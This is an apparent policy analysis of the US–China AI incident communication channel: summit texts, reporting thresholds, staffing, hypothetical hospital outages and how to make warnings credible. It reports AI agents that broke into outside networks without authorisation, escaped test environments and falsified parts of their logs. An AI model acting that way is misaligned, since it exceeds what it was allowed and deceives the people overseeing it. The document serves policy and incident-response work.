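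Private contacts were frequent that summer. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at the think tank New America, joined several discussions in Shanghai and Beijing and found them "very substantive". A Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in late August covered guardrails for AI, according to a post by Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who took part. Neither the public accounts of these meetings nor the reports about Mundie show which American proposals the Chinese side liked. The notification system may have been one of them, since it was the proposal that survived.

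### Why Beijing was interested

Three sources told Reuters that Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed the importance of the AI talks to their American counterparts in preparatory meetings, and that they saw the talks as a major result for the leaders' summit. In the week before the Reuters report, China's internet regulator had publicly warned about "extreme AI loss of control risks". According to American participants, the Chinese delegation in Geneva two years earlier had treated runaway AI as an academic question.

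OpenAI's incidents probably contributed to the change, but Chinese officials also wanted Xi's visit to succeed, and the AI talks gave both presidents something to announce. Beijing still had its other concerns. At about the same time, a blog connected to state media criticised Anthropic and insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models.

Three weeks before the summit, it was still undecided who would take part in the talks. China was considering He Lifeng to lead its side, and one alternative was Ding Xuexiang, a confidant of Xi's who coordinates technology and AI policy. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, might also attend. Washington did not seem to have settled on a date either. A Treasury spokesperson told Reuters that the two sides "may meet in October".

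### New York, 20 September

The two governments discussed AI during a weekend of trade talks in New York, where Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met He Lifeng. Bessent told reporters afterward that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to an Associated Press report (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). He compared AI to other activities that cross borders and said the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency". He also said the two governments now had an AI dialogue, which might meet again in two months.

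Bessent did not explain how the mechanism would work. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the Chinese account, has only one sentence on AI, which records that the two sides talked about it, and does not mention notifications. It names only He, Bessent and Greer. It is not public whether any science or security officials took part in the AI discussion.

Some commentators treated the notification mechanism as settled while it was still an American proposal that China had not publicly accepted. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, called it the "initial outcome" of the talks and thought other countries might copy it.

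The proposal was nevertheless a good starting point because it asked neither country to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development on 12 September. Trump had resisted such calls, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up, and China's leaders had also criticised the idea, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Sun of Tsinghua said the two countries would need only to recognise that both are vulnerable, not to trust each other's intentions first. He thought the proposal could become the first US–China mechanism designed specifically for AI crises.

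Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at RSIS in Singapore, agreed that such a mechanism was easily achievable but doubted that the two sides would use it well. The Straits Times recalled that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. This may be the closest historical parallel to a warning about a runaway agent, because the country that had caused the harm badly wanted to explain it.

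### The two texts

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. According to Global Times, Xi told Trump that the two countries competed in AI but had even more reason to cooperate, and that they should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other". He also suggested exchanging views on the "risks and benefits" of AI, a phrase that appears in both governments' lists of results.

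The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) shortly before midnight Washington time on 25 September. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints its contents. Xinhua published the Chinese list on 26 September, and China's State Council posted the same text on its website. The White House document and the Chinese list both summarize what the leaders agreed, and neither is signed.

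| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No such item, and "AI" throughout |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" the SI Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of the AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
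| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Apart from the first row, the two versions are so similar that negotiators must have agreed on the wording. The Chinese side then seems to have kept the old name for the technology and left out the claim that Xi had accepted a new name.

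The disagreement over the name is probably trivial. Trump wants American documents to use "SI" for ordinary AI, but researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that would far surpass people at almost everything. Under that definition, an "SI incident" might exclude the two OpenAI break-ins. The fact sheet does little to clarify the term, because it applies it to "the applicable emerging technologies" without naming them. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could exploit this ambiguity. The Chinese wording is safer because OpenAI's agents were clearly AI.

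The dates also differ slightly. The American version has "by November" and the Chinese version "in November", so only the American one would allow a meeting in October, the month the Treasury had mentioned. The Korea Times took the American date as a reference to the leaders' expected meeting in Shenzhen in November. Both texts call the meeting the "next" exchange, so both governments counted New York as the first.

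### What the wording leaves open

The word "incidents" matters much more, but neither text defines it. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Whether the channel covers the OpenAI cases depends on how it is interpreted. Neither case had a reported Chinese victim, so if the channel is only for accidents that harm the other country, the United States would have had no reason to report them to China. If it also covers accidents that might spread, or that reveal a dangerous weakness in a kind of agent that both countries use, the Hugging Face break-in would be an obvious candidate for reporting. An even broader reading would include attacks that a person ordered, as long as AI did much of the work. The two governments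 had not announced a notification threshold that would settle which reading applies.

The text is also weaker than the proposal Bessent described in New York. His "notification mechanism" suggests a duty to notify, while a "communication channel" could be just a hotline. The text drops his limit to incidents that could affect national security, so it covers more kinds of incident but commits each government to less. China may have wanted the softer wording, or the negotiators may have run out of time to agree on anything firmer, but neither side has published anything that settles which.

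Both texts omit several other ideas from the preparations. Neither mentions laboratories policing themselves or sharing threat information, and Harjani identified the lack of any role for companies as an important gap. Neither includes the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent announced in May, or the subjects Beijing was expected to raise, such as the release of future American models and restrictions on Chinese ones. The two sides seem to have kept what neither objected to and left the rest for later meetings.

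A private proposal published before the summit shows what a fuller agreement might have included. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, drafted with an AI model, suggested that Bessent and He lead a permanent dialogue. It would meet every quarter in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, with working groups active between meetings. It would cover many subjects, including incident notification, nuclear command, biological risks and financial stability. Bishop doubted that politics would allow such a dialogue. The September texts name one further meeting and no working groups on AI, and they give no date for opening the incident channel.

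### A dialogue inside the trade talks

On 24 September a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce, He Yadong, said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", Global Times reported. The mechanism is the regular series of meetings between Bessent and He Lifeng, and the New York talks were its eighth round. The spokesperson said China would stay in close contact with the US on follow-up work under the same mechanism.

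The leaders' lists differ somewhat from the ministry's account, as neither permanently ties the AI dialogue to the trade talks. The Chinese list endorses the trade mechanism in its fifth item and announces the AI dialogue separately in its seventh. The White House put AI under the heading "Making the World Safer for Americans", together with Iran and arms control, and listed the trade results elsewhere. So the ministry was describing who had run the first meeting, and perhaps also claiming the right to run later ones.

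If the ministry's description is accurate, the regular trade rounds could keep the AI dialogue going. The 2024 Geneva dialogue was not attached to any regular talks and stopped after one meeting.

The arrangement also ties the AI dialogue to the trade relationship. If a round of talks is cancelled over tariffs or rare earths, the AI meeting could be cancelled too, just as China cancelled military talks in 2022 over Taiwan. China could also ask for looser chip controls in return for cooperation on AI incidents, much like the "chips for safety" deal that Washington rejected in 2024.

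Finance and trade officials do not investigate cyberattacks or test AI models, and an incident like the one at Hugging Face would require people who do both. Bessent and He could set up the incident channel and have other agencies run it, but neither government has named any.

Military accidents will probably be handled through a separate channel. After its eight items, the Chinese list reports that the two armed forces agreed to conclude their memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the military work and the AI channel as parallel efforts, and found no major breakthrough at the summit. Separate channels make sense for ships and aircraft but are less convenient for an AI-enabled cyberattack, because the first officials to hear of one may not know whether it is a company's accident or a military operation,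 and therefore which channel to use.

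## How an AI incident channel could work

Neither government had published a design for the incident channel by early December 2026, so the detailed proposals all come from outside experts. Ruhl (2024) called for such a line in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, less than three weeks after the Geneva meeting. The fullest design is in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the AI policy think tank IAPS, wrote soon after the May 2026 summit. It recommends a voluntary line between civilian agencies that would carry only technical facts.

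Under any of the proposals, a warning has to get through the same six steps:

1. A company notices that its AI system has caused an incident.
2. The company tells its own government.
3. That government decides whether the incident passes the notification threshold.
4. A contact point sends a message to the other country.
5. The other side confirms receipt, checks the message and replies.
6. The two sides exchange further information until they have dealt with the incident.

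### From the company to the government

Steps 1 and 2 were never a problem for the US–Russian nuclear risk reduction centres, a frequently suggested model. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026) that the government sending a nuclear notification is also responsible for what it reports. With AI, the company has the facts, and some of the year's hacking incidents came to light only because companies reported them. Al-Sayed therefore considers a copy of the centres pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. A copy would be less useful without regulation, but it would still have some use because governments could ask each other questions through it as well as send warnings.

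A company may learn of an incident from its own monitoring, from the victim or from a stranger. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice on AI must look out for all three. They have to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and third parties a clear way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk. These measures might have helped in July, when Hugging Face disclosed its break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

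A company that knows of an incident may still have some time before it must report it. In California, developers of the most advanced models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Starting on 1 January 2027, New York will give large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, are much stricter. Operators of critical infrastructure must report the more serious incidents within one hour, and most other network operators must do so within four.

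| Rules | Who must report | Time allowed after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it, to the relevant authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
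| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators, to regulators | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |

The American deadlines are too slow for a first warning. A government whose hospitals are failing will want an answer the same day, and it may decide how to respond before even a 24-hour deadline passes. The deadlines are better suited to the fuller account a company could give later. The reports also go to state offices, which would have to pass them to Washington before anyone could use the channel.

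The Chinese deadlines are short enough, but they mainly apply to the operator whose network has been hit. Beijing would therefore learn quickly that a Chinese hospital was down, but might take much longer to learn that a Chinese laboratory's agent had disabled a hospital abroad. The American state laws have the opposite bias, because they apply to the developer that caused the incident.

A harm-based rule can also miss incidents that another government would want to know about. The California law was already in force when OpenAI found the Medicare breach in August, but it mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The breach hurt nobody, so the law probably didn't apply to it.

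In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model. This would be a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. For example, if the developer had claimed that its agent could not break into a protected network, a successful break-in would be reportable even if it did no damage. The developer would have to tell a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause and require companies to improve their security.

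Ortega designed the system for models that companies have released to the public, so it might have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. However, Ortega notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too.

Companies already exchange some information about flaws in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

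Triolo would set up domestic reporting systems first, but Elmgren and Koh would start on the channel now because those systems may take too long to mature. They are probably right about a line for questions and voluntary warnings, which needs little more than competent staff at both ends. But a government could not reliably keep a promise to report every serious incident unless its companies were required to report such incidents to it.

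### Which incidents to report

Triolo, Chan and Elmgren and Koh each suggest a different trigger. *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, a Tom's Hardware article that draws on a Reuters report, describes a broader trigger that the two governments might consider. Three cases help to compare them.

| Trigger | Hugging Face break-in | Medicare breach | Hospital shut down by an escaped agent |
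|---|---|---|---|
| Triolo: an agent gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country | Yes | No, because the portal is Australian | Yes |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Elmgren and Koh: danger to life or property that requires an urgent, large-scale response | Probably not | No | Yes, if the response is large enough |
| Tom's Hardware: a rogue AI anywhere in the world, or an action that could be mistaken for an attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |

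Triolo's trigger is practical because technicians can often detect a break-in long before they know how much harm it will do. It would also cover cases where an agent entered a sensitive network and broke nothing, which might worry a government more than a crashed website. However, it could send a duty officer a great many messages, because companies run agents billions of times and even a tiny share of those runs ending in unauthorized access would be a large number.

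Chan's trigger would limit the number of messages and reserve officials' attention for emergencies. It would also require the sender to judge the harm early, when even the hospital may not know whether it will be back to normal within hours. Elmgren and Koh's definition has the same difficulty, but it includes incidents that endanger people before anyone is hurt. They exclude gradual problems, such as a model slowly becoming less accurate, because these don't call for an emergency response.

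Sisson's distinction between research accidents and deliberate attacks helps officials decide what to do after an investigation, but is less useful at the start, when nobody knows the cause. Sisson's rule that news of an incident in nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders is easier to apply, because officials can see what has been hit. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US nuclear policy review suggests the country might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear strategic attacks, possibly including cyberattacks. An accident in nuclear command systems could therefore have far worse consequences than one in a hospital.

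Some proposals go beyond accidents. Elmgren and Koh would include the theft of a powerful model by criminals or other non-state actors, but would leave clearly hostile acts by states to other channels. Xiao would also have the two governments warn each other about unexpected behaviour in frontier models and newly found weaknesses in AI systems. These warnings could prevent an incident, but they are hard to send to a rival, who could use the description of an unfixed weakness in an attack. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

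In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan suggests beginning with "selective sharing" and negotiating detailed disclosure rules later. Each side would give limited information about incidents that concern it, and the two would discuss cases that are already public. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases would be good ones to start with. Neither government would have to reveal a secret, and officials would get some practice discussing an accident before one involved both countries.

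Two thresholds would probably work best. Serious harm, or an intrusion into a hospital, power grid or similar system, would require an immediate message. Other unauthorised access by agents could go into a periodic summary. This would keep most of the information that Triolo's trigger would provide, without requiring urgent messages about intrusions into minor websites.

Whatever threshold the two governments choose, each will decide for itself whether an incident has passed it. The September arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification, as Lonergan notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

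### Who sits at each end

The emergency contact points that Xiao proposes would be the quickest to set up, because the relevant agencies could exchange names, telephone numbers and secure addresses without creating a new institution. But the contact may be asleep or on holiday, or may not understand the message. The contact points therefore need a duty officer who knows whom to call, as the slow progress of OpenAI's warning through the Australian government showed.

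Triolo expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Elmgren and Koh would pair technical staff with diplomats. The State Department would lead on the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department already runs the American nuclear risk reduction centre. CAISI is the government's main contact with frontier AI companies and has agreements to test their models before release.

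The Chinese pair would be the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates AI. The head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department is also its coordinator for AI affairs, but the ministry lacks technical expertise. Elmgren and Koh therefore suggest that the CAC might lead instead, because it has the experts and its closeness to the political leadership could help it get permission to reply.

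The American end of the channel could also go to the White House's science office. Bill Bishop's draft proposal would have the office coordinate much of the technical work of a wider AI dialogue. Putting the channel there would bring it closer to the president, but CAISI could more easily find out from a laboratory what had happened.

Fudan University's Jiang Tianjiao wants a dedicated military hotline. He and Sisson set out their proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Jiang worries that one country's automated cyber defences might respond to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The officers running these systems would have the relevant facts, which a civilian duty officer might not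 be allowed to see.

Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes tend to disrupt military channels first. They also object to the 48 hours' notice that the defence telephone link normally requires, though that rule does not apply in a crisis.

Godek and Elmgren propose a compromise in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups, with technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists from both the military and civilian sides. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as a drone that flew where it should not have. This arrangement would bring the people who understand cyberattacks into one dialogue, but someone would still have to decide who answers the first message.

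A line between the leaders would be useful if an AI agent got into a nuclear command system, because only they could give a convincing assurance that no attack was coming. It would be a poor way to send a list of computer addresses, because each leader would need a briefing before speaking.

The line also has to keep working during the incident. An agent that disrupts telecommunications could cut off the people trying to report it, and one inside an email system might read or forge their messages. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has a project, CATALINK, to build a resilient global communications system for preventing or containing conflict. Its researchers Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing also need "a habit of talking". China declined the Pentagon's call after the balloon was shot down in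 February 2023, and better equipment would not have changed that.

For most incidents, a civilian duty desk with technical staff seems the best choice, as long as it can reach the military and the leaders quickly. The economic officials who run the AI dialogue could agree on the arrangement, but they should not have to handle the incident calls.

### Confirming, checking and following up

The duty officer who receives a message should be able to confirm its arrival at once, without implying that the government accepts its contents. The sender would then know that any later silence was due to an investigation and not to a broken line.

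China may find even this difficult. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". The two governments could reduce this delay by agreeing beforehand on what a duty officer may send without approval. This could include a confirmation and a short factual message, while anything about blame or compensation would go to senior officials.

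A standard form would spare the sender from having to write a diplomatic note in a hurry. Al-Sayed expects agreeing on short formatted messages would also force the governments to think through the technical and organisational questions. Elmgren and Koh suggest drawing on existing work such as the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, produced it to help policymakers understand incidents and identify risky systems, but an emergency form would have to be much shorter.

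Staff also need practice. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* recommends testing hotlines regularly and including AI incidents and cyber disruption in crisis procedures. Staff at the American and Russian nuclear centres practise by exchanging routine notifications, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov credit with helping to keep the line open after Russia invaded Ukraine. American and Chinese staff could practise by exchanging messages each month about publicly known incidents and sending test messages that require a person to reply.

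After confirming receipt, the other side would compare the message with its own records. For instance, if the sender says when an agent stopped, the victim can check whether the suspicious traffic stopped at the same time.

The two sides would then need to keep in touch. Godek and Elmgren include consultation and a review after each incident among the functions of their dialogue. The EU code offers a possible timetable, with updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Four weeks is far too long during the emergency, when the sides might speak every few hours, but it could work for the investigation. A review would also show whether the threshold and the form had worked, so the governments could change them before the next incident.

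### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose a laboratory in California is testing an AI agent one Monday in August. The agent gets out of its test environment, breaks into a hospital network in Shanghai and disables the systems for patient records and test results. It is 11 a.m. at the laboratory, 2 p.m. in Washington and 2 a.m. on Tuesday in Shanghai. This example assumes that both governments have staffed the channel and agreed on a form.

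| Hours after the outage | What China knows | What the United States knows | What goes over the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hospital's systems have stopped | The laboratory thinks that its test is running normally; the government knows nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Doctors are using paper and sending ambulances elsewhere; technicians see traffic from rented American servers | No change | Nothing |
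| 3 | The hospital has reported a skilled intrusion and altered logs; the CAC suspects an AI agent | No change | China gives the server addresses and the time of the outage, and asks whether the United States knows of an AI system using them |
| 3¼ | Washington has the question | The duty officer has begun calling laboratories and the company that rents out the servers | The United States confirms receipt and says it is investigating |
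| 6 | A second hospital has found the same intruder | The server company has traced the addresses to the laboratory, which has stopped the agent | The United States sends its first full message |
| 7 | The traffic stopped when the Americans said it did | The laboratory is searching its records for other victims | China confirms the match and asks what else the agent reached |
| 12 | Technicians are checking other hospitals and restoring systems | The laboratory has found three more networks that the agent entered | The United States sends the list and technical traces of the agent |
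| 24 | The first hospital has most of its systems back | The laboratory is still working out how the agent escaped | Both sides agree on when to speak next |

At the sixth hour, the American message might read as follows:

> A private American company's AI agent entered networks in China without authorisation, beginning at about 18:00 UTC on Monday. It operated from the server addresses listed below. The company stopped it at 23:40 UTC. No US government agency ordered or approved this activity. The agent may have entered other networks, and we do not yet know how it escaped. Please block the listed addresses and preserve your logs. We will send another update within three hours. A technical contact is available now at the number below.

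Everything in the message helps the Chinese authorities protect patients or judge whether an attack is under way. The United States can leave out the names of the company and the model, the laboratory's safety measures and the details of the escape. An apology or an offer of compensation can also wait. But if the agent used a weakness that other hospitals share, the United States should tell China how to fix it as soon as possible, even if a full description has to wait until American hospitals have fixed it too.

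The most sensitive sentence is the one about government involvement. Elmgren and Koh want the channel to carry technical facts, not claims about who was responsible, but without this sentence Beijing would not get an answer to the question that matters most to it. LaRoche, who called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" in an article quoted by The Straits Times, was worried about this kind of assurance. A sensible compromise would keep accusations out of the channel but let each government state what it knows about its own role.

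Even a truthful assurance has drawbacks. American officials would have to check with their intelligence agencies and the military before sending it. If they gave one after every accident, China could read something into their silence later. Beijing also might not believe the assurance.

Jiang's three descriptions are useful when the facts are less clear. At 3¼ hours, the United States can say only that the event is under investigation. It should not say that no American system was involved merely because no laboratory has admitted involvement. By the sixth hour, it can call the agent's activity unauthorised. It may need much longer to establish that the incident was accidental, since an employee could have helped the agent escape.

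The timetable is optimistic, since OpenAI took about a week after the peak of the Hugging Face attack to establish that its agents were responsible. At that speed, the United States would have little news to send in the first week. Its updates would still be worth sending, especially if they listed the companies and networks that investigators had already checked. Meanwhile, China could block the addresses and restore the hospital without waiting to learn the cause.

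### A Chinese agent in an American hospital

Suppose a Chinese laboratory's AI agent disables a hospital in Ohio at 2 a.m., which is 2 p.m. in Beijing. The hospital's staff see a skilled intrusion from servers in China. American officials have warned for years that Volt Typhoon was preparing to sabotage infrastructure, so many will suspect it first. By breakfast the outage is on the local news, and politicians are asking who did it.

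The United States sends the server addresses at the third hour and asks China to check them. The CAC can probably find out what happened faster than CAISI could in the first case, because it regulates the laboratory and can demand an answer, while CAISI relies largely on cooperation. If the laboratory ran the agent on its own computers, the CAC may know by early evening in Beijing that the agent escaped from a test.

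Beijing might then take days to decide whether to tell Washington. Its first message would not need to contain more than the American one did, and the sentence about government involvement would matter at least as much. But a Chinese duty officer could take a serious personal risk by admitting a failure to the United States before the leadership had agreed. The leadership would have to give permission before the accident, when it approved the form, for the message to arrive at the sixth hour.

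An open model would make the search harder. If somebody had downloaded the model and run the agent on a computer in a third country, neither the CAC nor the developer would have the agent's records. China might answer truthfully that it could not identify the operator, and Washington might think it was being evasive. China's answer would be more useful if China also listed the companies and servers the CAC had checked and offered to help examine the traces in Ohio.

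If an American warning is late, the likely cause is therefore that the laboratory has not told the government, and a stricter reporting law could shorten that delay. Such a law would not speed up a Chinese warning, which is more likely to be late because the government has not decided what to say.

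## Why warnings about cyberattacks are hard to give and to believe

Even if China's warning about the hospital in Ohio arrives on time and in the agreed form, American officials have to decide whether to believe it. A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could send the same message.

### Calling an attack an accident

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides attribution of an AI system's cyber operation into three separate questions: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Technicians in Ohio might trace the intruder to a Chinese laboratory within a day by examining its code and servers. They still wouldn't know whether an official in Beijing had told the laboratory to deploy it, and a decision to retaliate depends mostly on that.

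Large numbers of AI agents make warnings about cyberattacks harder to give and to believe. The Carnegie Endowment cautions that it is much harder to trace who is responsible when a few people act through many agents, and describes a case in which 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly ninety agents each.

A small calculation shows how much a message can help. The numbers are only an illustration.

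Suppose 100 incidents like the one in Ohio were made up of 50 attacks and 50 accidents, and the government concerned called each one an accident. Attackers and honest governments would all send the same denial, so the receiver would learn nothing from it, and the chance of an attack would stay at 50 per cent.

Suppose the receiver also asks for evidence, such as the laboratory's records of the test that went wrong. The sender can supply it after 90 per cent of real accidents, and an attacker can fake it 10 per cent of the time. The receiver then gets evidence in 45 of the 50 accidents and 5 of the 50 attacks. Since 5 of the 50 cases with evidence are attacks, the chance of an attack in these cases falls to 10 per cent.

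A more suspicious receiver might start out 90 per cent sure that an incident was an attack. Of 100 such incidents, it would expect 90 to be attacks and 10 to be accidents. Attackers would fake the evidence in 9 of the 90 attacks, and honest governments would supply it in 9 of the 10 accidents, so a receiver who saw the evidence would put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent.

| Chance of an attack before any message | After a bare denial | After a denial with evidence | If the sender cannot supply the evidence |
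|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 99% |

In both rows, the evidence divides the odds of an attack by nine because an honest sender is nine times as likely as an attacker to be able to supply it. The value of a log therefore depends on how hard it is to fake. If attackers could fake the records half the time, the 50 per cent chance of an attack in the first row would fall only to 36 per cent. A laboratory's logs are easy for its government to alter, and OpenAI's agents had already falsified small parts of theirs. Records held outside the sending country, for example by a foreign server company or another victim, are stronger evidence.

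If an American message gives the time an agent stopped, and the traffic in Shanghai stopped at that moment, China learns that the Americans have found the right agent and can control it. This check doesn't rule out that the Americans launched the agent, because a government that had launched it could also stop it on time.

To lower its estimate from 50 per cent to 10, the suspicious receiver needs a second piece of evidence that is as hard to fake as the first and independent of it. A second file from the same laboratory would add little, because anyone able to forge one could probably forge both.

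The last column shows that in one real accident out of ten, an honest sender has no good evidence to offer, perhaps because the agent deleted it, and the receiver becomes more suspicious. The two governments could reduce this danger by requiring laboratories to keep copies of their logs where the agents can't reach them.

Washington and Beijing would both start closer to the second row than the first, since each accuses the other of preparing to sabotage its infrastructure. Logs that might reassure Australia would leave either of them undecided. Sun, the Tsinghua scholar, argued in The Straits Times that an alert system does not need prior trust. The calculation partly supports him, because evidence shifts the odds just as much for a suspicious government, although that government needs more evidence to be convinced.

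Attackers rarely have much reason to pass off an attack as an accident, which is the best reply to the worry that they will. Governments accused of hacking usually deny any connection, as Russia did in 2016. A government that claims an accident gives up that easier denial by admitting that the system came from its territory and that one of its companies launched it.

An attacker that gave a detailed warning would also lose its access. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), by the American cyber conflict scholars Borghard and Lonergan, describes how a foothold that took months to build can disappear once the defenders learn of the flaw behind it. An attacker is therefore unlikely to send a list of the networks it has entered, especially before the victim has noticed anything, so an early warning that includes such a list should be fairly convincing. This reasoning fails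 if the attacker wanted only to disable the hospital and has already done so, because it then has little further use for its access.

### What a warning gives away

The sender of a warning is often least willing to share the most convincing evidence. A laboratory's logs may reveal how it tests its models and how an AI agent got past its safeguards. A government may know of an incident only because it was spying. If American intelligence saw an AI agent escape from a Chinese laboratory, a prompt warning would also reveal to Beijing that someone had access to the laboratory's network.

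A warning can also reveal a weakness that the sender has not yet fixed. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography uses mathematical methods to keep data private and prove who sent it. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when".

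The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American standards for *post-quantum* cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

The decision to keep the details secret depended on the risk. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail, one on a signature scheme called HAWK and one on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December weaknesses were in cryptography that people rely on, so a full account would have helped both defenders and attackers more.

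Even the American public got a confusing warning. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, citing private disclosures by AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the danger was. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been briefed on "a big deal" but could not give all the details. Bitcoin fell to a two-year low, according to The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption*.

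Britain, a US ally with its own experts, could vouch for a warning that outsiders had no way to assess. Its National Cyber Security Centre had heard of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse also declined to name the algorithms.

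The joint statement does not mention China. Global Times' *AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security* describes the worry in China that if a few foreign models find most of the flaws, other people will decide when the country can start to defend itself. That is a reasonable complaint for any country that isn't among the first to be told about flaws, whatever Beijing learned in this case.

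Suppose the incident channel had been running and Washington had considered using it to report such a discovery. An early warning would have helped Chinese banks and hospitals, as well as the American companies that exchange data with them. But a description of the weakness might have helped Chinese intelligence read American messages that still relied on the old methods. American intelligence would also have lost any chance to exploit the weakness in China. Most officials would probably have decided that these losses outweighed the shared benefit, and kept quiet.

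A government can give away less by sending the remedy without the reason. The NSA's public advice did this, protecting anyone who followed it without revealing how to carry out an attack. It worked because replacements for the weak algorithms already existed. If a flaw in hospital software has no fix yet, the sender can only advise the other side to disconnect certain machines, advice from which a skilled attacker can learn where to look.

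Advice without reasons also requires trust, and a public notice can be received badly. In Xiao's example, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Xiao lists this among the reciprocal actions that could undermine the dialogue. If the two governments want to exchange such notices, they should probably do it privately and give the developer time to respond before anyone publishes.

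Keeping a flaw secret may not delay rivals for long. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. A team from universities in Finland and China credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their research on cryptography, but the two companies seem to be continuing it, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). If a rival is likely to find the same flaw within months, secrecy offers less protection, and a government gives up less by warning others.

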